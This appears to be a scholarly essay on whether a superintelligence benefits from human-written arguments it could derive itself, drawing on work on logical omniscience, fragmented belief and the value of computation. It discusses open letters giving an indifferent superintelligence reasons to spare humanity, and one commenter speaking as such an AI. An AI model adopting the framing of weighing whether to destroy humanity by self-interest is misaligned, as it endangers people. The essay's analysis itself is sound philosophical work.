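# Whether a superintelligence gains anything from arguments it could have derived itself

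## The objection that a superintelligence would already have the argument

A superintelligence is a system that far outperforms humans in nearly every intellectual domain but has finite computation. Since at least 2007, people have proposed sending such a system a message, usually an open letter with reasons to leave humanity alive. A common reply to these letters, the redundancy objection, is that a superintelligence gains nothing from a human-written argument because it already has the argument or will derive it.

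The objection is plausible at first sight, since a system that reasons better than any human can presumably reach whatever conclusions humans have reached. But people constantly tell one another things the listener could have worked out alone, and both sides seem to find this useful. The question is what a reasoner gains from an argument it could in principle have found, and how much of that gain remains when the reasoner is very fast.

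In *Writing For The AIs*, Scott Alexander (2025) considers whether a good argument for atheism on his blog would make future AIs that read it more likely to be atheists. He expects not, mainly because the training companies use to shape a model's values will outweigh whatever the model picks up from any one text. If that training somehow played no role, he sees two possibilities. An AI might take a weighted average of everything in its training data, in which case his essay would have almost no effect. Or it might think the question through for itself, in which case a superintelligence "would be able to ponder far beyond my essay's ability to add value". Anyone who wants to write for AIs therefore has to find a "sweet spot" where a good essay stands out from millions of junk comments and thousands of journal articles, and still has something to offer a reader whose abilities keep growing.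 Alexander asks what theory of AI motivation would produce that result, but does not supply one.

The 2023 letter *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, by Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues, lists many self-interested reasons for an indifferent AI to spare humanity, including future trade with other AIs and the chance that the AI is living in a simulation built to test it. One commenter replied that a superintelligence "already knows all the arguments you manage to put forward" and asked what the letter was for. Another, writing as an AI with no interest in humans, predicted that it would "eventually become effectively capable of thinking of everything".

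The redundancy objection is easily confused with two other worries. *Epistle to the Successor* (2025), a reworking of the same letter, asks whether its reasons would be legible to a mind with radically different concepts. That is close to the opposite complaint, because it supposes that the reader cannot take in the argument, rather than that the reader already has. The other worry concerns training. A text can change a model by being part of its training data, whether or not the model ever weighs what the text says, and a third commenter thought this was the letter's only real chance of doing any good. The redundancy objection does not apply to that effect, because it concerns a reasoner that already exists, reads an argument and considers it on its merits.

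### Arguments, evidence and pointers

An argument, in the narrow sense that the objection needs, only draws out consequences of things the reader already accepts. In *Logical omniscience*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes explaining to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. Take a two-digit number with digits a and b. It equals 10a + b, which is 9a + (a + b). Since 9a is always divisible by 3, the number leaves the same remainder on division by 3 as a + b does. Schwarz says his daughter could not have replied at any step that she hadn't known that. She already knew what the digits stand for and that 9a is divisible by 3. The explanation made explicit what she already knew, and she still seems to have gained something from it.

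The rule was derivable in principle for her, meaning that she could reach it by reasoning from what she already knew, given unlimited time and computation. In this sense, every theorem that follows from the axioms of arithmetic is derivable for anyone who accepts the axioms, including theorems whose shortest proof would take longer than a lifetime to read. Epistemic logicians, who study the logic of knowledge and belief, make a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) explains that some of them count all the consequences of what a person knows as implicit knowledge, and reserve explicit knowledge for the part that the person is also aware of. The redundancy objection infers that a superintelligence already has an argument, or at least might as well have it, because it could derive it, and most of the difficulty lies in that inference.

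Other messages bring new evidence. In their letter, Miller and colleagues promise to treat kindly any superintelligence that respects humanity, if it turns out to be in a simulation they have some influence over. A superintelligence can't deduce from axioms that four particular people made this promise, so it has to learn that from the world. *Dear Superintelligence*, another such letter, leaves the reader to judge whether it contains anything new to them, but its author swears an oath that every word is true to the best of his knowledge. The oath adds testimony but no inference. A superintelligence might predict from other evidence about humans that somebody would make such promises and swear such oaths, in which case they too would tell it little. But that prediction could be wrong even if its logic were sound.

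Even when a text is pure argument, a reader can learn something about what humans find persuasive, or what they fear, from the fact that someone wrote it. The objection concerns only how much the argument's content helps with the question it addresses.

A pointer is a message that directs a reasoner to an argument, or to a question worth asking, without adding new evidence about the world. The 2023 appeal closes with an almost pure example. It concedes that a superintelligence could think of better reasons for sparing humanity than those in the appeal, and asks the superintelligence to find them. That request contains no premises or steps. An argument written out in full also directs the reasoner, but it supplies the steps as well.

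### Why an omniscient reasoner learns nothing from an argument

The redundancy objection is certainly correct for a logically omniscient reader, one that is certain of every logical truth and believes everything that its beliefs entail. Nobody thinks humans are like this, but many formal theories of knowledge and belief imply that everyone is, and the term comes from a complaint about that implication. Jaakko Hintikka, who founded the modern logic of knowledge, noticed in 1962 that a person may know one thing and fail to see that it entails another, particularly if both are complicated.

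Bayesian theories, which represent beliefs as probabilities, have the same feature. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, trace it to two principles, both of which follow from the ordinary axioms of probability:

- If A logically entails B, then the reasoner is at least as confident of B as of A.
- The reasoner gives every tautology (a statement true by logic alone) probability 1.

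Neither principle makes an exception for entailments that are hard to see. Together they fix in advance what any valid argument could do to the reasoner's beliefs, and Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, shows how. Call the uncertainty of a claim 1 minus its probability. She proves that the uncertainty of a conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of the premises from which it validly follows, a result whose importance she credits to Ernest Adams:

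u(C) ≤ u(A₁) + u(A₂) + … + u(Aₙ)

This argument is simplified from the appeal, and its probabilities are invented. First, other powerful agents will learn how the AI treated humanity. Second, if they learn this, the AI will lose their trust by destroying humanity. Third, if the AI would lose their trust by destroying humanity, it would lose more by destroying humanity than by sparing it. The conclusion is that the AI would lose more by destroying humanity than by sparing it. Suppose the AI gives each premise a probability of 0.95, and so an uncertainty of 0.05.

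The probability that at least one of the three premises is false is at most 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.15, so the probability that all three are true is at least 0.85. Because the argument is valid, the conclusion is true whenever all three premises are true, so its probability cannot be lower than the probability that they are all true. The AI must therefore give the conclusion a probability of at least 0.85 before anyone has stated the argument.

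Edgington illustrates the step about joint probability with two matches, of lengths 0.9 and 0.8, laid lengthwise in a box of length 1. End to end they would measure 1.7, so they must overlap by at least 0.7. In the same way, if two claims have probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the probability that both are true must be at least 0.7.

If a valid argument has three premises, each with a probability of 0.95, its conclusion has a probability of at least 0.85. If the premises are independent, the probability that all three are true is about 0.857, and the conclusion may be more likely still because it could be true for other reasons. The guaranteed minimum falls as premises are added. With twenty premises at 0.95, the uncertainties add up to 1 and the minimum is zero. This is how each ticket in a large lottery can be almost certain to lose even though some ticket wins. A long chain of speculative premises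 may therefore commit even a perfect reasoner to very little, but writing the argument out for that reasoner would not fix this weakness.

Edgington asks what follows for someone who *recognises* the argument as valid, and that condition is important here. An ordinary reader might give each premise a probability of 0.95 and the conclusion 0.3 without noticing that these numbers conflict. Once somebody spells out the steps, the reader has to raise the conclusion's probability or lower a premise's. Many arguments fail at this point because the reader doubts the conclusion more strongly than they believed the premises, and so gives up a premise. Either way, the argument has changed what the reader believes.

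A logically omniscient reasoner recognises every valid argument as valid, so it has no such conflicts to discover and has already decided whether to accept the conclusion or doubt a premise. Telling it that the argument is valid doesn't change its beliefs either. Let V be the claim that the premises entail the conclusion. V is a logical truth, so the reasoner gives it probability 1, and its probability for the conclusion C after learning V is p(C and V) / p(V) = p(C) / 1, the same as before. As Skipper and Bjerring put it, "you cannot learn what you already know". Since the reasoner's beliefs don't change, neither do its decisions. If reading takes any effort, the letter is a small net loss, and Miller and colleagues apologise to their reader for the processing power it will use.

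None of this carries over automatically to a bounded reasoner, one with limited time, memory and computation, however large the limits. A bounded reasoner has logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about claims that logic or mathematics already settles. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, describes a first-year student who has just learned to draw up truth tables and has to check Peirce's Law, (((p → q) → p) → p). The formula is a tautology, so on the orthodox theory the student ought to be certain of it from the start. Pettigrew finds it obvious that the student is not irrational to begin unsure and grow more confident as each of the four rows comes out true. In his theory, working out a logical fact is a kind of learning, much like making an observation, because it rules out possibilities that the student could not rule out before.

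Someone might answer that a superintelligence is not like a first-year student, and that an ideally rational mind would be omniscient. Philosophers disagree about the second claim. Pettigrew accepts it for ideal agents with no limits on computation, processing or storage. Dogramaci argues in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* that the requirement is indefensible on any reading of "ideally rational". The dispute matters less here than it may seem to, because a superintelligence as defined above has computational limits and Pettigrew's ideal agent does not. Even if every rational mind *ought* to be omniscient, that gives us no reason to think any actual machine will be.

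### Three versions of the objection

People who say that a superintelligence would already have the argument could mean at least three different things.

- **A.** It already believes every consequence of what it knows.
- **B.** It finds whatever humans can find.
- **C.** It can rederive the argument so cheaply that being told saves almost nothing.

Version A is logical omniscience, and if it holds, the proof above settles the matter. But it is a very strong assumption to make about a machine. If the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, follows from the usual axioms of mathematics, then a reasoner of the kind described in A was certain of it as soon as it accepted the axioms, without doing any work. *Rational Credence Through Reasoning* (Dogramaci 2018) describes the orthodox demand as "immediate and permanent certainty in all logical truths".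 For a system that has to compute, being certain immediately is at least as hard as being certain of every logical truth.

Version B is a weaker claim than A, because it only compares the system with people. Humans can find only a tiny share of all arguments, so a system could have every one of those and still be ignorant of nearly everything its knowledge entails. B resembles relative efficiency, the property of a system whose judgements a given group, such as humans, cannot predictably improve on. It is also easier to test than A, since a single argument that humans can find and the system keeps missing would refute it. The commenter who wrote that a superintelligence already knows whatever the authors "manage to put forward" seems to have had something like B in mind. But B doesn't specify when the system finds the argument, and an argument found after the decision is of little use. The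 commenter who played the part of the AI said "eventually", and admitted that until it knew better it would probably keep humans around in some form.

Someone who holds version C can grant that the system does not have the argument yet but deny that this matters, because the system could derive it so quickly. Suppose an argument would take a human researcher a year to find. A reasoner that does the same work a million times faster needs about 32 seconds, and a letter that saves its reader half a minute hardly seems worth writing. Alexander's remark is probably closest to this version, since he imagines a system that takes up the question by itself and has ability to spare. How good C is depends on what else the system could do with the half-minute and how many other inquiries of that length compete for its attention. It also depends on whether the system would have taken up this question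 without a pointer, because the derivation takes half a minute only once the system has started on it.

Only A is an explicit claim of logical omniscience. B and C are not about *all* consequences, and their defenders may not need the assumption at all. But "whatever humans can find" and "almost nothing" may sound right only to someone imagining a reasoner that can think without using time or computation.

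## Information held but not found in a word puzzle and a chess game

According to version A, a superintelligence believes everything that follows from what it knows. People fall far short of this with hard theorems, but they also fail to use facts they already know, even when getting from the fact to the answer takes hardly any reasoning. In *Fragmentation and information access*, the philosophers Elga and Rayo (2019) ask whether any English word ends in the letters MT. Most people who hear the question know the word "dreamt" and can spell it, but many still get stuck.

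If someone had announced earlier that day that "dreamt" is an English word ending in MT, the listener might well have thought, "I knew that already." The listener therefore already had enough information to solve the puzzle of finding such a word, and Elga and Rayo ask why it wasn't trivial. They answer that people can have information available for one purpose and not for another. The "reverse" phone books that hackers prized in the early 1980s illustrate this. They contained the same listings as ordinary phone books, but ordered by number instead of by name. A hacker who had a number and wanted a name could find it at once in a reverse book, but might have to read hundreds of pages of an ordinary one.

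Human memory is one-sided in the same way. In another of their examples, a man called Jack can't say who lives in apartment 23-H, but when asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she lives there. Neither saying that Jack believes she lives there nor denying it explains why he can answer only one of the two questions.

### Access tables

Elga and Rayo describe people like Jack with an access table, which pairs each kind of situation with the information that the person can immediately use in it. This is a small one for somebody stuck on the MT puzzle:

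| Situation | Information available |
|---|---|
| Writing "dreamt" in a letter | The word's spelling, D-R-E-A-M-T |
| Hearing "Is 'dreamt' an English word ending in MT?" | That it is |
| Hearing "Is there an English word ending in MT?" | Nothing that helps |

When the solver gets the answer, the third row changes and the first two do not. The shortest message that would cause this is the word "dreamt". A hint, such as "try past tenses", might also work.

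The table doesn't specify how a mind works, so it can describe minds that work very differently. Nor does it require that the person stored the information beforehand. Elga and Rayo borrow a comparison from the logician Rohit Parikh, in which a customer who wants a book quickly doesn't care whether the seller has it in a warehouse or prints it to order. By this standard, a machine would have access to an argument if it could rederive it the moment it needed it, which is close to what a defender of version C has in mind.

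### A decision theory for a divided mind

The idea that beliefs come in separate fragments goes back to the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker. Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs were inconsistent, but he relied on different ones in different situations and never had to act on all three at once. When he put them together, he concluded that the street and the railroad both ran roughly northeast-southwest.

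Elga and Rayo (2021) build a decision theory on this idea in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*. They begin with Professor Moriarty, who has given John Watson a difficult logic problem and will set off a bomb unless Watson answers correctly by noon. Seconds before noon, Watson hears that Moriarty has left the answer on a note within easy reach. Obviously Watson may look at the note. But on standard Bayesian theory he is already certain of the answer, so looking would take a little effort and gain him nothing. The redundancy objection likewise implies that he should leave the note alone.

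One could simply drop the rule that everyone is certain of logical truths. But then nothing would stop Watson from being more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny, and that really would be irrational. What seems right is to require people to respect obvious entailments and to excuse them from the rest. Elga and Rayo show that this can't work if a person has only one set of probabilities. Take a chain of sentences in which each obviously entails the next. If a person respects each step, their confidence never drops along the chain, so

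q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ)

and therefore q(A₁) ≤ q(Aₙ). Long proofs consist of obvious steps, so a person who respects every obvious step respects the whole proof, however hard it is to find.

Their solution gives each person several credence functions (assignments of probability), one for each "choice condition". A choice condition is a type of situation in which the person acts, such as working on the puzzle with the word "dreamt" in mind. Each function is coherent, and in each condition the person should do whatever has the highest expected utility according to the function for that condition. A person with only one function is the standard Bayesian agent.

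Elga and Rayo apply logic to each row separately. They call a sentence salient if the person is attending to it, and they require each row's function to treat words like "and" and "not" correctly for the salient sentences and for what one can build directly from them. They call this local coherence. If Watson is attending to "it is sunny" and "it is windy", he can't be more confident of both together than of either one. The requirement doesn't cover sentences he isn't attending to. Every obvious step then appears in some row, but no row has to contain all of them.

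Elga and Rayo's example of someone competent but not omniscient is Gottlob Frege, shortly before he opened a letter from Bertrand Russell in 1902. Frege had invented the logical system he was working in and understood it as well as anyone. In the letter, Russell pointed out that one of the system's basic laws entails a contradiction. On Elga and Rayo's account, that information was available to Frege only when he was attending to the particular instance Russell had picked out, which he had not done before the letter came. The case is relevant here because the letter gave Frege a consequence of his own axioms and was still a disaster for his life's work.

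#### Choosing what to attend to

When Watson's attention moves, he enters a new choice condition, and the logic that is obvious there becomes available. In the model, every row of his table then updates on it, in the way that a Bayesian updates on an observation. Moriarty, in a second story, offers Watson a bet on this sentence, where S stands for "it is sunny" and W for "it is windy":

((S & ¬W) ∨ S) & (¬(W & S) & ((S & W) ∨ W))

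The bet costs £5 and pays £100 if the sentence is true. At first Watson sees only a long formula that might well be true. Then he looks at its parts and sees that the first bracket is true exactly when S is, the last is true exactly when W is, and the middle part rules out S and W together. The sentence therefore can't be true, so he declines the bet.

Elga and Rayo treat each shift of attention as an action whose expected utility depends on Watson's current probabilities. Suppose he initially gives the sentence a probability of 0.3 (an invented figure). Betting at once is worth 0.3 × £100 − £5 = £25 to him. If he expects a little thought to settle the matter, he can think first and bet only if the sentence turns out to be possible and true, which is worth 0.3 × £95 = £28.50. Thinking first is therefore worthwhile if he values the time it takes at less than £3.50. He compares his options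 in the same way at each later point. He will probably learn something by examining a new part of the formula, but probably not by returning to a part he has just looked at or recalling a sweet childhood memory.

This works well for Watson because all the parts are on the page in front of him. The person stuck on MT can't decide to attend to "dreamt", because they would have to think of the word first. Elga and Rayo can still assign the option an expected utility, since they mean their rule as a way to assess the person from outside, not as a procedure the person follows. But a hint from someone else can put the word into the solver's mind, which no deliberate choice by the solver could do.

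### A missed mate in two

Schwarz explained divisibility by 3 to his daughter without telling her anything she didn't know. His second example is from chess. He makes a move without seeing that it lets his opponent checkmate him in two moves. Someone could explain afterwards that the opponent can move a bishop, that he then has to do either A or B, and that each allows a different checkmate. Nothing in this explanation would be new to him, since he already knew how bishops move and could see where every piece stood.

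Some theorists model such mistakes with impossible worlds, so that a player who overlooks the mate gives some probability to an impossible situation in which his move was safe. Schwarz asks what that situation would be. The bishop might be unable to reach its square, or it might get there and pose no threat. No answer seems right to him, because he never believed anything of the kind, and he describes his problem as "one of access, not ignorance".

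Fragmentation ought to suit this case well, and Schwarz thinks it more promising than impossible worlds but still too crude. A typical player can combine two or three relevant facts and act on the result, but fails with seven or eight. If the facts were in separate fragments, it is hard to see why three of them would combine so easily, and if they were in the same fragment, all eight should combine. Schwarz suspects that the general problem is retrieving information in the needed format from a large store that holds it in many formats. The conversion may be too hard, or the relevant part of the store may be poorly indexed.

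### Bjerring and Tang's objection

Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, turn a similar worry into a proof. They argue against a strategy of Stalnaker's that Elga and Rayo develop. Stalnaker represents what someone believes as a set of possible worlds, the ways things could be if that person's beliefs were true. A logical truth holds in every possible world, so on this picture everybody believes every logical truth. Stalnaker says people seem not to because they don't know a fact about language, namely that a certain complicated sentence expresses a truth. This knowledge about language would itself have consequences that people miss, so he adds that it is spread over different fragments.

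Bjerring and Tang accept both parts of the strategy and examine a single fragment. Suppose it contains a few premises and the rule that whenever "A" and "if A, then B" are true, "B" is true. The premises and the rule then hold in every world that the fragment leaves open. Because possible worlds are complete and consistent, every conclusion that follows by repeatedly applying the rule also holds in all of them. Within that fragment, the person therefore already knows everything that the rule can yield from those premises, which Bjerring and Tang call local omniscience. Two premises and the rules for two logical connectives are enough to produce extremely complex theorems.

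A defender could reply that the premises and the rule never occur in the same fragment. Bjerring and Tang think this breaks up the mind too far. Someone could then accept "Rome is hot" and "if Rome is hot, there are many fountains in Rome", and we would have no reason to expect them to conclude that there are many fountains in Rome. The defender could instead reply that people might know the rule only in particular instances. But first-year logic students learn it in its general form, and it would be strange if learning it made them omniscient.

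Elga and Rayo can also reply that the later conclusions aren't salient and so needn't count as obvious. Bjerring and Tang anticipate this reply with an example in which someone is attending to two sentences, S₁ and S₂, to the rule for "and", and to the conjunction "S₁ and S₂". The next step is "S₂, and S₁ and S₂", which has no new parts. Bjerring and Tang don't see why this slightly longer sentence should escape the person's attention, and they think Elga and Rayo need to give an account of salience that explains why it would.

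I think the objection succeeds against the model as it stands, which Elga and Rayo themselves call a toy. In a note, they report a card example from Dogramaci that makes even local coherence look too strict. A player knows that the chance of an ace is 4/52, of a heart 13/52, and of the ace of hearts 1/52. Local coherence requires the player to give "an ace or a heart" a probability of exactly 16/52 at once, and many sensible players wouldn't. Egan (2021) adds in *Comments on Elga and Rayo* that everybody he knows, including some very good logicians, would fail the test. But these complaints are that the theory credits people with too much logic, and they give no reason to doubt that people get stuck on MT or overlook a mate in two.

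### How a system processes what it holds

In *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, Onofri (2025) replies to Bjerring and Tang by dropping fragmentation as the explanation and looking instead at what a system does to its representations and how long that takes. He starts with Stalnaker's example of a machine that receives two whole numbers. One component registers whether the first is odd or even, and another does the same for the second. Together their states determine whether the sum is odd or even, but nothing the machine does depends on that. If an engineer adds a third component that compares the other two, the machine can report whether the sum is even. It has gained access to information it already held, without receiving any new information about the numbers.

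On Onofri's definition, a system has access to some information, in a given condition and for a given behaviour, if it is disposed to make that behaviour depend on the information. He describes a machine that takes two formulas and tries to transform the first into the second by applying a rule of inference. If it succeeds within a fixed time, it reports that the first entails the second. Otherwise it stops without reporting anything. Such a machine can confirm that s₁ entails s₂ and that s₂ entails s₃, but run out of time before confirming that s₁ entails s₃. Bjerring and Tang thought fragmentation could not produce this pattern. The machine produces it without having two sets of beliefs.

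This explanation also suggests an answer to Schwarz's question. If the machine has time for three steps, it will find only what follows within three steps, and with more time it can find more. The explanation fits chess better than fragmentation does because, as the philosopher Zeynep Soysal has pointed out, a person doesn't stop knowing the rules or the position during a game.

Onofri says explicitly that he is describing stipulated machines, not human minds. Explaining an actual person's mistake would take experiments on how people carry out the operations and how much time and effort each one takes. He also has no general principle for deciding which kinds of access amount to belief. Still, his account is more useful here than an access table. A table records what a mind can use and when, but not the mechanism, so we can't use it to work out how the rows would change if the mind became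 a million times faster.

### What a better index would change

Version A would be false of people even if they never had to reason for more than one step, because they don't always use what they already know. So the objection can't rest on what a system has stored. It also can't rest on a superintelligence having read the letters, and all the arguments in them, during training, because having read a text doesn't guarantee that one will use it when making a decision. The person stuck on MT has read the word "dreamt" many times, and language models also sometimes fail to produce what they have learned.

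A superintelligence might still have much less trouble than people do finding information it already holds. If it kept its vocabulary sorted by last letters, the MT puzzle would take a single lookup. Even without such an index, a computer can scan half a million words in a fraction of a second. The missed mate is nearly as easy to find. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so the opponent's move, the reply and the checkmate make about 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 sequences, which any chess program can check almost instantly. A hint that may save a person several minutes, or the game, would save the machine almost nothing.

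Indexing has limits, though. Elga and Rayo note that arranging information for one purpose often makes it harder to reach for another, a problem familiar to database designers. Stalnaker's adding machine is a small example. Once the third component controls its output, the machine can report whether the sum is even, but no longer whether the first number is. A larger mind can keep many indexes, but each serves a kind of question that somebody, or the system itself, expected.

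Combinations are a bigger difficulty. Suppose a system holds a million facts and can test a billion billion combinations of them per second. It can test every set of three, about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ of them, in a fifth of a second. Testing every set of eight, about 2.5 × 10⁴³ of them, would take roughly 60 million times the age of the universe. A sensible reasoner would test far fewer sets by using a good sense of which facts belong together. Still, speed alone lets a system find arguments that join a few facts long before it finds those that join many, so it can still benefit from being given an argument that joins eight scattered facts when it would gain nothing from one that joins three.

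An index helps a system only if the system consults it. Egan imagines that he has promised to pick up his children from school, but the promise doesn't come to mind, so he stays at his desk working on his comments. He would have remembered at once if anyone had asked. By Elga and Rayo's rule he acts rationally, since working is the best option given what he has in mind. The chess player is in a similar position if he never wonders whether his move is safe. For a reader in that position, the useful part of a message may be the question it raises, even if the reader could answer it in a millisecond.

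## A bet on a distant digit of pi and the cost of thinking

The chess player and the person stuck on MT failed to use something they already had. People also choose not to derive some conclusions because doing so would take more effort than it is worth. The statistician L. J. Savage, one of the founders of the modern theory of rational choice, raised such a case against that theory in 1967. Suppose someone has to bet money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, the bettor would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

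This follows because mathematics alone settles what the digits of pi are. Suppose the digit is 7. A logically omniscient bettor then gives "the digit is 7" a probability of 1 and gives the other nine digits 0. Anyone who gives each digit one chance in ten, as most of us would, is incoherent by this standard. The usual complaint against incoherent bettors is that they accept bets they are certain to lose, and it seems to apply here. Someone who gives 7 one chance in ten should be happy to sell, for £1.50, a ticket that pays £10 if the digit is 7. Since the digit is 7, the sale is certain to lose £8.50, but the seller couldn't have known this without doing the computation. Savage asked whether one could improve the theory by "making allowance within it for the cost of thinking", or whether that would lead to paradox.

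The philosopher Ian Hacking replied in the same year that the problem arises for any consequence of what a person knows, not only for digits of pi. His remedy was to count something as possible for the bettor if the bettor doesn't know it to be false. A 3 in that position then remains possible until somebody does the computation, and it is coherent to give all ten digits equal probability. By this definition the ticket is no longer a sure loss, because it loses in only one of the ten cases that the bettor can't rule out. Computing the digit eliminates the other nine cases, much as filling in a truth table did for the student checking Peirce's Law.

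*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) credits the statistician I. J. Good with distinguishing two kinds of rationality in 1952. Type I rationality means following the axioms of decision theory however much reasoning that takes, while Type II rationality takes the cost of reasoning into account. A Type I bettor has to know the digit, but a Type II bettor should guess if computing it would cost £12 and the bet would win £10.

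Good also proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, and raises it if the information might change the choice. So a reasoner can justify turning down a relevant argument only if the argument isn't free, for example because it takes time to read.

### The value of computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), treat each computation as an action. A computation changes nothing outside the machine, except that time passes, so it can only help by changing what the machine does next. Otherwise it just delays the machine's action. The value of a computation is the expected utility of the action the machine would choose afterwards, allowing for the delay, minus the expected utility of the best action it could take now.

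Horvitz and colleagues write the same idea as a formula. In the simple case where costs subtract directly from payoffs, the value of thinking for a time t is

EVC(t) = (expected payoff after thinking for t) − (expected payoff of acting now) − (cost of thinking for t)

and the machine should stop thinking when no t gives a positive value.

Their example is a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. A computer has to recommend whether to put her on a ventilator. If she is in respiratory failure, any delay risks a cardiac arrest, but a needless ventilator could mean a long hospital stay and perhaps pneumonia. The ventilator is the better choice if the probability of respiratory failure is above some threshold. The computer works out this probability from a network of 37 medical variables, which it can split into 144 smaller problems. Solving them all, at about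 12 seconds each, would take nearly half an hour.

The computer can give upper and lower limits for the answer at any time, and in a typical run the gap between them halved about every 36 seconds. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the limits after 72 seconds are 0.5 and 0.75 (the threshold and the position of the limits are invented). Every value between those limits favours the ventilator, so more calculation would only delay her treatment. In the sample cases that Horvitz and colleagues tried, the estimate could cross the threshold well before the calculation was complete.

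They also define the value of perfect computation as what a machine would gain by having the complete answer instantly, without computing it. No real computer can provide that, but a reliable message from someone who has already done the computation comes close.

### Choosing a program instead of an action

*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) includes the effort of thinking in the decision problem. The agent chooses a Turing machine, a mathematical idealisation of a computer program, which takes the problem as input and outputs an action. The agent's payoff depends on both the action and the machine's "complexity", which might be its running time, its memory use, or how hard it is to think of.

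In one of their examples, an agent must either say whether a number is prime or pass. A correct answer wins $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and passing wins $1. Halpern and colleagues expect many agents to pass on all but simple inputs. This holds only if about half the numbers are prime, since a blind guess is then worth nothing on average. But only about 4 per cent of the numbers below 2⁴⁰, the range they suggest, are prime, so an agent given one at random could answer "not prime" without thinking and expect to win more than $900.

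The agent faces Savage's difficulty again when it picks a program. For any particular number, the best program is the one that prints the correct answer and halts, which takes almost no computation. The agent doesn't know which program that is. Halpern and colleagues therefore let the agent be unsure what each program will output, how long it will take and whether it will be right. To do this they include situations that are mathematically impossible, such as one in which 15 is prime. Schwarz could find no impossible situation that fitted his missed checkmate, but they are easy to list for Savage's bet, because there is one situation for each of the ten digits and all but one are impossible.

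When a model includes computation, information can be valuable because it reduces the computation needed to reach an answer. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) describes a secret number between 1 and 1000, locked in a safe whose combination is 40 binary digits long. Learning the secret is worth $1,000,000. The first 20 digits of the combination reduce the number of combinations left to try from 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, to 2²⁰, about a million. By the obvious calculation these digits are worth nothing, because they don't change the probability of any possible secret. Yet at one try per second, they cut the time needed to try every combination from roughly 35,000 years to 12 days. A machine that made a million tries per second would need about 13 days without the digits and one second with them.

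Nobody could deduce the first half of a combination from what they already know, so it isn't an argument. But Halpern and Pass say that faster search algorithms are valuable for the same reason that half the combination is, and a reasoner could in principle work out an algorithm alone.

### The cost of deciding whether to think

Savage worried about paradox because deciding whether to think also takes thought. To choose between computing the digit and guessing, the bettor has to estimate how much effort the computation would take and how much it would help. That estimate may not be worth making either, and finding out whether it is would take still more thought. This is the regress problem, and the model of choosing programs doesn't remove it. Halpern and Pass's *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), which develops the game-theoretic version of the model, assumes that agents understand the cost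 of each program and acknowledges that calculating the relevant probabilities might be costly.

One common reply is that decision theory is about which act to choose and doesn't require anyone to calculate. The lecture notes *Bounded Rationality* illustrate this with a person on a walk, who at any moment could add 181 and 457 or start humming the national anthem. The walker couldn't consider every such option at every step, but the principle of maximising expected utility only requires them to *take* the best one, and habit can be enough for that. Elga and Rayo said much the same about their rule for shifting attention. I think this answers the charge of paradox well, since there can be a fact about how much thought would have been best even if nobody works it out. But it doesn't much help someone who has to build the reasoner.

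Engineers usually stop the regress with a rule that takes little computation and that the machine follows without deliberating. Horvitz and colleagues acknowledge that calculating the value of computation can involve significant overhead, so they simplify it by treating every answer between the current limits as equally likely. They also propose using idle time to run simulated cases and record how quickly each method narrows the range of possible answers, so that in an emergency the machine mostly looks up the result. Russell and Wefald's best-known shortcut is to assess each computation as if the machine would have to act immediately afterwards.

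Rules that take little computation make mistakes, though, and a pointer can help with some of them. Suppose an argument has eight steps, and the reasoner's decision would change only after the eighth. A reasoner using Russell and Wefald's shortcut sees no value in the first step, because taking it and then acting would lead to the same action as before, so it never starts. If someone hands it the whole argument, it can assess reading all eight steps as a single computation, and that may well look worthwhile.

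### What a pointer is worth

We can now put a price on a pointer. The formula below is this reference's own reckoning, and it uses four quantities:

- B is the payoff from acting on the right conclusion.
- U is the net payoff of the reasoner's best unaided course, after subtracting the cost of any thinking.
- s is the chance that the pointer is sound.
- k is the cost of reading and checking it.

Assume that checking always reveals whether the pointer is sound, and that an unsound pointer leaves U unchanged. With probability s the reasoner then gets B, and with probability 1 − s it falls back on U. It pays k in both cases, so its expected payoff with the pointer is

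sB + (1 − s)U − k

Without the pointer it would get U. Subtracting U gives the value of the pointer:

s(B − U) − k

Suppose the prize in Savage's bet is £10 and computing the digit costs £12. A guess wins one time in ten, so it is worth £1 on average, whereas computing the digit would lose £2. The best unaided option is to guess, so U is £1. A pointer that is certain to be sound and costs nothing to read and check is therefore worth £10 − £1 = £9.

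If the cost of computing the digit falls to £0.10, the bettor should compute it and keep £9.90, so the same pointer is worth only £0.10. The table covers the range between these two cases and adds the omniscient bettor.

| Cost of computing | Best unaided course | U | Value of a certain, free pointer |
|---|---|---|---|
| £12 | Guess | £1 | £9 |
| £6 | Compute | £4 | £6 |
| £1 | Compute | £9 | £1 |
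| £0.10 | Compute | £9.90 | £0.10 |
| Nothing (omniscient) | Bet on the known digit | £10 | £0 |

Such a fall in the effort required is realistic. In 1967 the longest calculation of pi ran to 500,000 digits, and an ordinary laptop can now produce that many in about a second. The redundancy objection is exactly right about the last row of the table and nearly right about the second-to-last row. Version C of the objection, which relies on rederivation being easy, concerns the second-to-last row.

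In every row, the pointer is worth the cost of computing the digit or the £9 gained by knowing it instead of guessing, whichever is smaller. So if a reasoner would have computed the answer anyway, the pointer saves it only the cost of the computation, however large the prize. With a prize of £10 million and a computing cost of £0.10, the pointer is still worth £0.10. It is worth millions only if the reasoner would otherwise have acted without the answer, for instance because of a deadline. For a decision as large as whether to spare humanity, the value of an argument therefore depends mostly on whether the reasoner would have reached it before acting.

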